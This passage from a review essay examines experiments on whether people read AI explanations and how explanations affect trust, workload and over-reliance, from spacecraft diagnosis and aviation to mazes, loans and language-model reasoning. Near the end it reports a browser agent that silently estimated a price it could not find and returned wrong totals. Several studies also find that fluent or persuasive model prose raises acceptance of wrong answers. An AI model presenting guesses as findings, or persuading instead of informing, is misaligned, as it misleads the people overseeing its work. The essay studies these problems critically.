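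The first tests compared working with the assistant to working without it. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan et al., 2022) describes a simulation of a NASA training habitat in which graduate students with varying knowledge of aerospace engineering each dealt with five faults with an early version of Daphne and five without it. The researchers examined how the assistant affected workload and situation awareness. *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with 12 people. Neither study shows the effect of the explanations alone, because people without Daphne also lacked its alerts and suggested causes.

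In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) divided 30 people into three groups, which worked with an agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Each person completed one session with explanations of the agent's recommendations and one without. The researchers measured performance by how many faults people diagnosed correctly and how long they took, and used questionnaires to measure trust, workload, situation awareness and confidence.

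| Measure | Did explanations raise it? | Did the agent's accuracy affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Yes | Yes |
| Trust | Yes | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness | Yes | No significant effect |
| Confidence | Yes | Yes |
| Workload | No improvement reported | Yes |

Ratings and performance agree here too, for much the same reason as in the coffee experiment. The person has to decide what is wrong with the spacecraft, and the explanation gives the agent's grounds for suspecting a particular fault, so reading it is part of the diagnosis. In Minecraft, people who read the tree learned about the agent, but reading took time away from building the house.

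The trust results are less reassuring. Explanations significantly affected how much people trusted the agent, but its accuracy did not. If an inaccurate agent can earn as much trust as an accurate one by explaining itself, people are likely to over-trust it. However, the experiment was much better at detecting the effect of explanations, because it compared each person's trust with and without them. It tested accuracy by comparing groups averaging ten people, and individuals differ a lot in how readily they trust.

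Daphne's explanations can also vary in detail. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) gave each participant one session with basic explanations, which described in words how likely each fault was, and one with advanced explanations, which gave numbers and detailed justifications. For a failure of the equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the air, for example, a basic explanation might describe the fault as "likely", while an advanced one might give a probability of 70 per cent (an invented figure) and list the readings that point to that fault. Each session included cases with a fairly clear diagnosis and cases with a highly uncertain one.

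Participants did worse when uncertainty was high, and the advanced explanations especially improved their performance in those cases. This makes sense because a person who sees that two faults are almost equally likely has a reason to check the readings, and the justifications identify which ones matter. But the advanced version added both numbers and reasons, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

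Longer explanations didn't help Minecraft novices compared with having none, but the more detailed version helped people diagnose difficult faults. Dutta and colleagues present fault diagnosis as time-critical work, so the need for speed doesn't by itself make detail useless. However, the 2025 experiment measured speed without comparing tight and loose deadlines, and the 2026 experiment varied uncertainty, not time. Neither shows how much detail people could use under a tight deadline.

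### Army aviators and a panel of reasons

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 qualified US Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. The experiment took place in 2025 on a desktop program that imitates the mental demands of a cockpit. Each aviator had to do four things at once:

- press a button within five seconds when a warning light came on;
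- change radio settings on hearing their own call sign;
- keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick;
- manage pumps to keep two fuel tanks near the right level.

A simulated assistant could take over any of these tasks and performed at a fixed level of about 80 to 85 per cent. It estimated the aviator's workload from the combination of tasks in progress. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the assistant either offered to take over a task or took it without asking, depending on the session. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, it offered the task back or returned it.

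In half of the sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a change, and let the aviators adjust, to some extent, how the assistant made its decisions. In the other half, they saw only the switches showing which tasks were automated. Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of panel condition and handover method. They had no deadline for reading the panel, but the four tasks continued while they read.

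The table averages results across the two handover methods. "Clear" means the panel had a statistically significant effect after correcting for the number of measures.

| Measure | Panel hidden | Panel shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload after the session (0–100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | Not clear |
| Workload rated every 30 seconds (1–10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | Not clear |
| Trust in the system's performance (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.1 | Not clear |
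| Rated understanding of the system (1–7) | 5.1 | 5.0 | Not clear |
| Share of time relying on automation | 10.5% | 11.5% | Not clear |
| Rate of looking back at the joystick task | 3.6 | 2.9 | Clear |
| Rate of looking back at the fuel task | 2.4 | 2.1 | Clear |
| Warning light score | 65.2 | 67.5 | Clear |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Clear |

Showing the reasons didn't raise the aviators' trust ratings, and it didn't change how much they relied on the automation or how long they watched the tasks it was handling. The aviators also didn't feel that they understood the system better.

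The gaze results are some of the best evidence here that an explanation takes attention away from the task. With the panel on the screen, aviators looked back less often at the joystick and fuel tasks, which change constantly. But their scores on those two tasks hardly changed, so they may have had attention to spare. The gaze measures also don't include time spent looking at the panel, so the panel may have drawn their eyes away, or they may have checked the tasks less because it showed them what to expect.

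### Did the panel raise the aviators' workload?

Vogl and colleagues conclude that it did. Their evidence is a statistical combination of ten measures, including ratings, pupil size, heart activity and task scores, which differed clearly between sessions with and without the panel. They also write that the panel made multitasking and monitoring of the lights worse, and these were the only two measures that showed a clear effect when tested individually.

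The averages in the same report suggest the opposite. Vogl and colleagues reversed the signs of the task scores in their table so that a higher number always means more workload. Multitasking efficiency is listed as −0.62 and −0.64 without the panel, and as −0.76 and −0.83 with it. The lower scores with the panel therefore indicate a lower workload and more efficient multitasking. The warning light scores show the same pattern.

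The text and table also conflict on situation awareness. According to the text, the aviators predicted what would happen next better without the panel, but their average prediction score in the table is about 0.29 without it and 0.63 with it. The text and table are consistent on comprehension, which was better without the panel (about 0.78, compared with 0.70 with it). Swapped column headings would explain the multitasking, warning light and prediction figures, but the comprehension figures would then contradict the text.

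The researchers built the combined measure with principal component analysis, which condenses many measures into a few new scales. The method doesn't determine which end of each scale means "more workload", so a clear difference between sessions could be a rise or a fall. The panel evidently changed how the aviators worked, but their own ratings show no added workload, and the published averages don't support the claim that the panel made them worse at multitasking.

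The handover method had a more consistent effect. Aviators' measured time watching the fuel task while it was automated averaged 26 per cent when the assistant took tasks without asking, and 13 per cent when they decided for themselves. Their trust ratings didn't differ clearly between the two methods, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed this difference. Vogl and colleagues interpret it as greater trust when aviators have a choice. Aviators with a choice may instead have handed over the fuel task at moments when it needed little watching.

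The aviators also scored higher on comprehension when they made the decision themselves (about 0.84 compared with 0.64). The questions may explain some of this difference, because one was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people are more likely to remember that if they made the decision themselves.

Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the reasons during demanding flight and showing them in training or on request. Their experiment didn't test showing them on request. In the worker and fetcher game, people with a button did no better than people whose display was always on.

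## Choosing whether to read when there is no deadline

People who skip an explanation in a hurry might have skipped it anyway. The deadline experiments can't rule this out, because none of them compared how often people opened explanations with and without a time limit. A rough baseline has to come from other experiments, in which people had no time limit or had several minutes per decision.

### Predicting which students would drop out

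In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Laura Spillner and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis of 283 people recruited online. Participants saw a table of grades, credits, debts and family background for each of 15 Portuguese university students, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI system's suggestion and made a final choice. The researchers report no time limit, and some people spent several minutes on a single choice.

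About a quarter of the participants saw only the suggestion. The others also saw which pieces of data had most influenced it, shown in a bar chart, a written description or coloured highlighting in the table. The suggestions came from a simulated system in the first round of the experiment and from a deliberately weakened statistical model in the second. Both were correct for 11 of the 15 students.

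Half of the final choices took less than 5.9 seconds, enough time to read about 24 words at 240 words a minute. This figure includes people who had no explanation to read, so it understates how long the others spent. Compared with people who had no explanation, those with highlighting took 1.9 times as long, those with a bar chart 3.2 times, and those with text 4.0 times. People evidently read some of the explanations, though the comparison is imperfect because the charts and texts appeared only in the second round, which had different participants.

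In that round, the researchers also hid a test in one of the explanations, an instruction to pick the answer that went against both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87 per cent did not follow the instruction.

Spillner and colleagues first thought this meant that hardly anyone took the task seriously, but quick answers were no worse than slow ones. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people took longer over harder cases.

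The test also concerned the easiest of the 15 students, and every participant's first choice was right and matched the AI's suggestion. With their answers just confirmed, participants had the least reason to read the explanation, so the rate for other explanations could be quite different from 87 per cent. A few people may also have read the instruction but refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

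People took nearly twice as long over the final choice when the AI disagreed with them as when it agreed. After a disagreement, they switched to the AI's answer 43 per cent of the time. They switched more often when the AI was right (48 per cent) than when it was wrong (34 per cent), so they could tell good advice from bad, but not well.

Their accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent on the first choice to 72.3 per cent on the last. Copying every suggestion without reading anything would have given an accuracy of 73.3 per cent.

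The written explanations mostly seem to have made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw text switched in 77 per cent of disagreements when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong. The groups were small and the researchers didn't test the difference, but if it is typical, the text barely helped these people tell good advice from bad.

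### Optional detail in a code-security tool

The people in the dropout experiment had the explanation in front of them. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) recorded what people opened when the details were optional. Their tool uses a language model to explain each warning from programs that scan code for security holes. These programs produce many warnings, some of them false.

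The newest version of the tool starts with a one-sentence summary and short sections on what the problem is, why it matters, where it is and how to fix it. A longer expert account, called the deep dive, is one click away. The tool also lists the steps by which unsafe data moves through the program, each with a short explanation the programmer can open and a link to the relevant line of code.

The 24 participants spent 15 minutes with this version and 15 minutes with an older one. The researchers gave them five warnings per session and told them they didn't have to finish. Since a typical warning took 3.5 minutes, most people got through only two or three, so they were still under some time pressure. Usage logs for the new version cover 16 people.

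| What people could open | Times opened | People who opened it (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep dive | 12 | 6 |
| Explanation of one step | 134 | 12 |
| Link from a step to the code | 106 | 11 |
| Definition of a security term | 149 | 12 |

Participants recorded about 2.6 verdicts per session on average, so these 16 people probably judged about 41 warnings. If so, they opened fewer than one deep dive for every three warnings, but more than three step explanations per warning. The totals exaggerate the contrast because each warning has several steps and only one deep dive. Still, twice as many people opened at least one step explanation as opened a deep dive.

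A step explanation is short, and the programmer can check it against the code immediately. In interviews, participants said they based their trust on their own reading of the code and valued the steps for quickly taking them to the right place. They rated the new version easier to use than the old one, but no more trustworthy.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that the short explanation was enough for most warnings. That is hard to reconcile with the participants' accuracy, which averaged only 53 per cent with the new version, counting "unsure" as wrong. People who left the deep dive closed may not have known enough to judge the warning, but the experiment can't show whether opening it would have helped them.

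### A rule for when reading pays

Reading costs time and effort, and it pays only if it prevents a mistake. A simple rule, offered here as an illustration and not as an established law, compares the two:

read if p × d × L > c

- *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, as the person sees it.
- *d* is the chance that reading the explanation would reveal the error.
- *L* is the loss the person would avoid by catching it.
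- *c* is the cost of reading.

Suppose an operator thinks the agent is wrong 20 per cent of the time, an explanation would reveal half of its errors, and each error caught saves 10 points. Reading then saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.0 point on average. If reading takes six seconds and the operator loses 0.1 points per second, the loss is 0.6 points, so the operator should read, although small changes in these numbers can reverse the decision.

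| Situation (invented) | p | d | Expected gain | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Read |
| Each second costs twice as much | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Skip |
| The agent seems more reliable | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | Skip |
| The explanation reveals few errors | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Skip |

Time pressure raises c, because reading the explanation leaves less time for the decision. It can also lower d, if the operator has no time left to compare the explanation with the map. Cognitive load also raises c, because it makes reading harder. Over-trust lowers p. Any of these can lead an operator to leave the explanation unopened, so a count of clicks can't show which one was responsible.

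Skipping can be the right choice, as it is for the operator in the third row if the agent really is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. But if the agent is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the operator believes the rate is 5 per cent, the operator loses an average of 0.4 points per decision by skipping.

The dropout experiment fits the rule fairly well. Participants' first choices were right 65.5 per cent of the time and the AI's suggestions 73.3 per cent. If participants and the AI made errors independently, the AI would be wrong about 16 per cent of the time when it agreed with the participant and about 41 per cent when it disagreed. Participants didn't know these figures, but anyone with some confidence in their own judgement would be more suspicious after a disagreement. Participants did take longer when the AI disagreed with them, though they may have spent some of the extra time rereading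 the student's data instead of the explanation.

Even without a deadline, c wasn't zero. Participants came from a website where people do studies for money, so anyone who finished early could start on something else.

The rule also leaves out cases where reading an explanation leads someone to reject good advice. If that happens in 10 per cent of the cases where the agent is right, and each mistake loses the same 10 points, the operator in the first row loses 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 points on average. The gain from reading then falls from 1.0 to 0.2 points, and skipping the explanation becomes the better choice.

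An explanation can also make bad advice more convincing, in which case d is effectively negative. In an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations improved the students' decisions when the algorithm was right but made them worse when it was wrong, so the students would have caught more of its errors without them.

### Mazes that were easy or hard to check

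In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a similar account. They argue that over-reliance is partly a choice, because people follow the AI when checking its answer takes more effort than it seems to be worth, and that explanations help only if they make checking much easier.

The five studies involved 731 people recruited online, most of whom earned a flat $4 for about 20 minutes' work. The researchers report no deadline. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. One kind of explanation highlighted the AI's path to its chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

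The first four studies varied the size of the maze, the form of the explanation and the reward. The table shows how much each change reduced the odds of accepting a wrong answer. The last column converts the researchers' estimates, which appear to be in log odds, into the factor by which the odds fell. A factor of 5.7, for example, would reduce over-reliance from 50 to 15 per cent.

| Maze | Comparison | Odds of accepting a wrong answer |
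|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | Highlighted path instead of no explanation | No clear difference |
| Medium (25 × 25) | Highlighted path instead of no explanation | No clear difference |
| Hard (50 × 50) | Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Lower by a factor of about 5.7 |
| Medium | Highlighted path instead of a path in words | Lower by a factor of about 5.1 |
| Hard | Highlighted path instead of a path in words | Lower by a factor of about 5.1 |
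| Hard | Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | Lower by a factor of about 2.5 |

The exact factors are uncertain. The one for highlighting in hard mazes could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 16.

In an easy maze, people could find the exit themselves and would have noticed most wrong answers without the explanation. The explanation could therefore prevent few mistakes, so L in the rule was small. Solving a hard maze alone took a lot of effort, while following a coloured line took very little.

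The path in words ("left, up, right...") contained the same information as the highlighting, but people had to trace it through the maze one step at a time. They over-relied about as much with this explanation as with none. This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters, although the wording may also have lowered d, because people can easily lose their place.

The third study tested how far over-reliance could fall. In one version, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Each of them probably saw only three wrong answers, so the true rate of over-reliance may be a little above zero. The blue line is also closer to an error alarm than to an explanation, and an AI system that could detect when its path crossed a wall could choose another path.

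The bonus raised L, and people became more careful. But the comparison combined people who saw the highlighted path with people who saw only the AI's answer, and the second group could have become more careful only by working on the maze itself. The result therefore doesn't show that the bonus made people read explanations more. Among the vehicle controllers, higher stakes barely affected requests for the fuller display.

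All four of these studies kept the explanation on the screen the whole time and measured whether people caught mistakes, not whether they looked at the explanation. The second and third also reused results from the first, so the rows of the table are less independent than they look.

Vasconcelos and colleagues turned to mazes after cutting short two earlier studies because there seemed to be no large effect. In those studies, people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. Even in the version meant to be hard, with five paragraphs, many people said they had just skimmed or searched for key words, so the highlighting saved them little work. Switching to a task better suited to their theory was a reasonable way to test it, but it means the positive results come from a task in which checking an explanation was far easier than solving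 the problem.

Many explanations don't have this advantage. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which found that explanations from AI systems of that period didn't reduce over-reliance. One task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, which people could easily do alone. Another used questions from the American law school entrance test, and the explanations were arguments that took about as much effort to follow as the questions. Reading the explanations saved little effort in either task.

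### What people would give up for an explanation

In the fifth maze study, 76 people put a price on explanations. The study used *cognitive effort discounting*, a method from psychology that measures how much money people will give up to make a task easier.

After practising with the AI, participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer, which earned 100 credits, and doing it with the answer and an explanation, which earned 50. The offer for the explanation option went down each time they took it and up each time they refused it. After five choices, the offer should be close to the amount at which the person finds both options equally attractive. Someone who ends at 40 credits is giving up 60 for the explanation, or about six cents in a medium maze.

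(The formula printed in the paper doesn't quite follow this procedure. If someone takes the explanation twice in a row, it lowers the offer from 50 to 25 and then raises it to 37.5. If the software used the same formula, the prices are less exact than they look.)

People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a path described in words. Both results are in the direction the rule predicts, and they show what people did with small amounts of real money instead of what they said on a rating scale. But the amount they gave up reflects every benefit of the explanation. A highlighted path also makes the maze easier to finish when the AI is right, which is most of the time, so people may have been paying mainly for convenience.

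Payments for advice are harder to interpret. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) reports a game in which people paid for advice from an older kind of AI adviser. People whose adviser gave explanations offered an average of 1.77 coins for its advice, while those whose adviser gave none offered 1.01. The difference was clear for two of the three kinds of explanation and borderline for the third.

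These people were buying advice that came with an explanation, not the explanation itself. They may have offered more because the explanation made the adviser seem more reliable. If so, the explanation would have lowered p, which would have given them a reason to pay more for the advice but less reason to read the explanation.

### Loan officers who preferred not to know

People may also turn down an explanation even when they would lose nothing by reading it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. An AI system predicted whether borrowers would repay, and participants' decisions could determine what happened to real loans of $10,000.

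Rand (2026) reports in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* that 2,512 participants had to decide on loans for two unemployed applicants. The AI gave one applicant less than a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and the other more than 90 per cent. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the safer loan, or override it and approve both. Before deciding, many could choose whether to see an explanation of the predictions.

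Chan's (2025) preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, included no conditions with a deadline. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80 per cent of participants chose to see the AI's predictions when they had the choice, but only about 45 per cent chose to see the explanation. The plan let only about a quarter of participants decline the prediction, so the two figures don't come from exactly the same people.

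The experiment also varied how participants earned their bonus. Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, says some received a fixed 50 cents, while others could earn a dollar if the loan was repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction, but also about nine percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

The explanation could reveal that the AI had counted an applicant's race or gender as a risk. Participants who learned this were more likely to override the AI and approve both loans, which could lose them a repayment bonus. Someone who wanted both to earn the bonus and to feel fair was better off not reading the explanation, a choice Chan calls wilful ignorance.

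People with a repayment bonus probably didn't skip explanations just because they cared only about the prediction. Chan tested this possibility by replacing the applicants' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. The difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared. If people with a repayment bonus had found explanations irrelevant, they should have skipped these as well.

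For these participants, c included more than time, because reading might have made them choose between money and a clear conscience. A faster or simpler explanation wouldn't remove that choice, and could make it harder by making the discrimination more obvious.

### More useful, but worth less to the buyer

A second lending experiment removed the conflict over fairness. Participants could earn money by correctly guessing whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. An AI had labelled the borrower high risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that showed whether the gap was the reason.

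To find out what participants would really pay, Chan used a standard procedure from economics. The participant names the most they would pay, and the computer then draws a random price. If that price is lower, the participant buys at that price. Naming a false amount can only make them pay more than they wanted to or miss a price they would have accepted.

Participants then learned, without giving anything up, that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the gap caused the high-risk label, and a correct guess earns 10 points.

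| What caused the label | Chance that the borrower defaulted | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| The gap | 30% | Repaid |
| Something else | 90% | Defaulted |

Without the explanation, the participant's best guess is "defaulted", which is right 60 per cent of the time. With the explanation, the participant can make the best guess in each row and be right 80 per cent of the time, so the explanation is worth 2 points. Before learning about the certificate, the participant might have assumed that the borrower had been fired. The best guess would then have been "defaulted" in both rows, so the explanation would have been worth nothing.

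Real participants did the opposite, offering 25.6 per cent less for the explanation after learning about the certificate. Offers rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when the experiment took participants through the reasoning. This rise makes it less likely that the first group's offers fell just because people were tired of being asked.

This is a problem for the rule as a description of behaviour. People may well weigh the benefit of reading against the effort, but they can misjudge the benefit, and in this experiment they got its direction wrong. They seem to have treated the new fact as a substitute for the explanation, when the fact was mainly useful in combination with it.

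The same mistake could matter for experts, who often know things the software doesn't. A doctor who knows that a patient's heart is failing has a particular reason to check whether the AI took it into account, but may feel that knowing it makes the explanation unnecessary. Chan's participants weren't experts, and the loan task involved fairly intricate reasoning, so it isn't certain that doctors would make this mistake in their own field.

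### Other reasons to read or look away

In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) offer a broader theory of why people seek explanations. It is a position paper with no new data, and it draws on Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein's work on why people want information in general. In their theory, people consider whether an explanation will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding.

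The rule covers only the first of these. The other two can be added as extra terms:

read if p × d × L + feeling + understanding > c

Explanations had a negative emotional value for the loan officers with a repayment bonus. The students in the tutoring program described earlier may have placed a high value on understanding, since they were there to learn. Someone predicting whether a stranger will drop out of a Portuguese university has much less use for that understanding. The plan for the second lending experiment in *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025) similarly separates curiosity and a sense of control from practical usefulness.

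Beretta and Rinzivillo also list biases that distort people's answers to the three questions. People who rely too readily on automation see little point in checking it. People who overestimate what they already know dismiss an explanation as redundant, as may have happened when Chan's participants learned about the certificate. Others ask for too many explanations because they believe that understanding a prediction will let them change the outcome, even when they have no control over it.

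The theory has three motives and enough biases that researchers can easily explain any result afterwards. They can attribute reading an explanation to curiosity or a desire for control, and skipping it to overconfidence or fear of what it might reveal. The theory becomes testable when an experiment changes only one motive, as Chan did by replacing race and gender with a phone number.

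## Fluent explanations from language models and software agents

Most of the experiments with vehicles, puzzles and mazes used charts, highlighting or short texts that the researchers had prepared. A language model can write smooth, confident prose in support of almost any answer, including a wrong one. This prose may help a reader find a mistake, but it may also make the answer sound as if someone has already checked it. In the reading rule, that impression would lower p, the reader's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, even if the text contains no good evidence.

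If people use fluent explanations to check the agent's work, d′ should rise. If they take the explanations as reassurance, they should mainly agree more often, which makes c more negative.

### A finding that weakened on revision

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, none with a stated deadline. Its first version, from April 2026, described a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations from language models made people more confident and more reliant on AI without improving their decisions.

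Its most striking figures came from visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. When the AI was wrong, people rejected its answer and found the right panel 16.2 per cent of the time if they saw a language model's explanation, and 37.5 per cent of the time if they saw a probability for each option.

The August 2026 revision gives the same figures but no longer claims a paradox. It reports that the differences in recovery between the four kinds of AI help were not statistically significant (p = .055). If all four were equally good, chance would produce differences at least this large in about one experiment in 18, slightly more often than the usual cutoff of one in 20.

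Each group had 20 people, who each saw four wrong answers, so the percentages amount to 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. A larger experiment with the same design wouldn't settle the matter, because the groups had different puzzles and different AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers with prose, while a specialised puzzle-solving network supplied those with probabilities. Claude's mistakes may have been harder to correct. The measure also required people to solve the puzzle, which people without AI did only 24.6 per cent of the time. Someone who recognised a bad explanation but then chose another wrong panel counted as a failure.

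The claim about confidence came from a separate experiment with 27 people, who answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy went from 37.0 to 49.8 to 48.8 per cent, and their confidence from 3.66 to 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. The explanations therefore seem to have raised confidence without raising accuracy, though some of them were heat maps instead of prose. No comparison group had a third try without an explanation, so people may have become more confident just from looking at the puzzle again.

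The third experiment used logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Eighty people each answered ten of them with help from ChatGPT-5, which got six right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Experts' explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
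| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the model's prose helped people accept good answers and correct bad ones, though they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. They also gave the prose the highest average ratings for clarity, understanding and trust. The paper prints identical test statistics for recovery from errors and for accuracy, so one may be a copying mistake, but separate comparisons confirm the gain in accuracy.

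The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every answer option, so readers could compare the options instead of reading a case for only one. The questions were also in words, like the explanations. A reader of prose about a visual puzzle has to turn it back into shapes, much as people in the maze study had to trace a path described in words. In the first version of the paper, the researchers attributed the different results to this extra cognitive load, but they didn't measure it.

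### Prose that tries harder to persuade

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o explain its predictions in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The 320 online participants judged whether a student would pass a class, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. A quarter of them saw only the predictions. Every participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

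Neither the style of the explanations nor leaving them out made a clear difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase for the persuasive version was not statistically significant, and reliance levelled off with the extreme version. Having an explanation seems to have mattered more than how persuasively it was written.

Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. This is more consistent with the explanations reassuring people than with helping them check the predictions, but the researchers looked for the pattern only after seeing the main results, so it needs confirming.

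People took longest to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, though individuals varied widely. The text appeared word by word and timing started only once it was complete, so the recorded times exclude most of the reading. The researchers mention no deadline. An operator with ten seconds to decide would have to fit both the reading and any hesitation afterwards into that time.

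Other evidence on fluent text is mixed. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, adding explanations to a language model's plans didn't significantly change how much people trusted the model. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent after they read a model's analysis. But the analysis led a small proportion of them to abandon right answers, and some participants wrote that they had deferred to it because it seemed expert.

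### Reasons for and against an answer

If explanations that argue only for the AI's answer reassure people, adding the case against the answer might make them check it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with high school graduates, using questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Few participants could solve the questions, so they had to judge the AI's answers largely from what was on the screen.

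The AI, DeepSeek R1, was right on four of the eight questions each person saw. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement and had no stated deadline. Each of five groups had 25 people. One group saw the model's *reasoning trace*, the text it generates while working towards an answer. Another saw a summary of that trace, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots show.

The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

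| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.2 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.3 |
| Case for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.5 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.6 |
| Case for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports part of this. People who saw only the case for an answer accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, while those who saw the two-sided explanation accepted the fewest wrong answers. But the full trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones (measured by d′) at least as well as the two-sided explanation did, although its main effect was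 to make people more willing to accept answers.

Palod and colleagues also state that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their own figures, false trust was highest, at 47.3 per cent, among people who saw no explanation, and between 40.9 and 43.9 per cent in the other groups. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with little knowledge of the subject couldn't judge a bare answer. That is probably true, but it means the explanations were useful to them. With groups this small, many of the differences could also be due to chance.

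The two-sided explanation still looks like the best choice where a wrong acceptance does much more harm than a wrong rejection. Visible flaws may help in a similar way. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. An inconsistency gives the reader a specific point to check, though it makes the prose less smooth.

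### Favourite formats and planted errors

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for presenting a model's reasoning. They recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. They had planted a single error in some of the solutions. They don't mention a deadline.

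The table shows four of the formats.

| Format | Chosen as overall favourite | False alarms on sound reasoning | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The researchers describe a mismatch between what people prefer and what helps them check. The gap in locating errors between plain steps and the plan format is large, but the preference for the plan format is only 13 people against 11. The false alarm rates also differ less than they seem to, since they fit about two false alarms among 26 sound solutions for plain steps and five among 24 for the series of smaller problems.

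The mismatch is clearer when people were asked which format best supported critical evaluation. Sixteen chose the series of smaller problems and only six chose plain steps. Yet people located errors about equally well with both, and raised fewer false alarms with plain steps.

In ratings taken during the task, plain steps scored highest both for how easy the reasoning was to understand (4.12 out of 5) and for how far people would rely on it (4.04). Plain steps also had the best checking results, but a designer who went by the vote for an overall favourite would have chosen the plan.

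### Checking an agent's finished work

A person overseeing a software agent has more to check than a single answer. Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, logs its plan, its actions, its reasons for them and screenshots of the pages it visited. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how people check such logs in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

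In the first, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Many participants complained that the log was long and repetitive.

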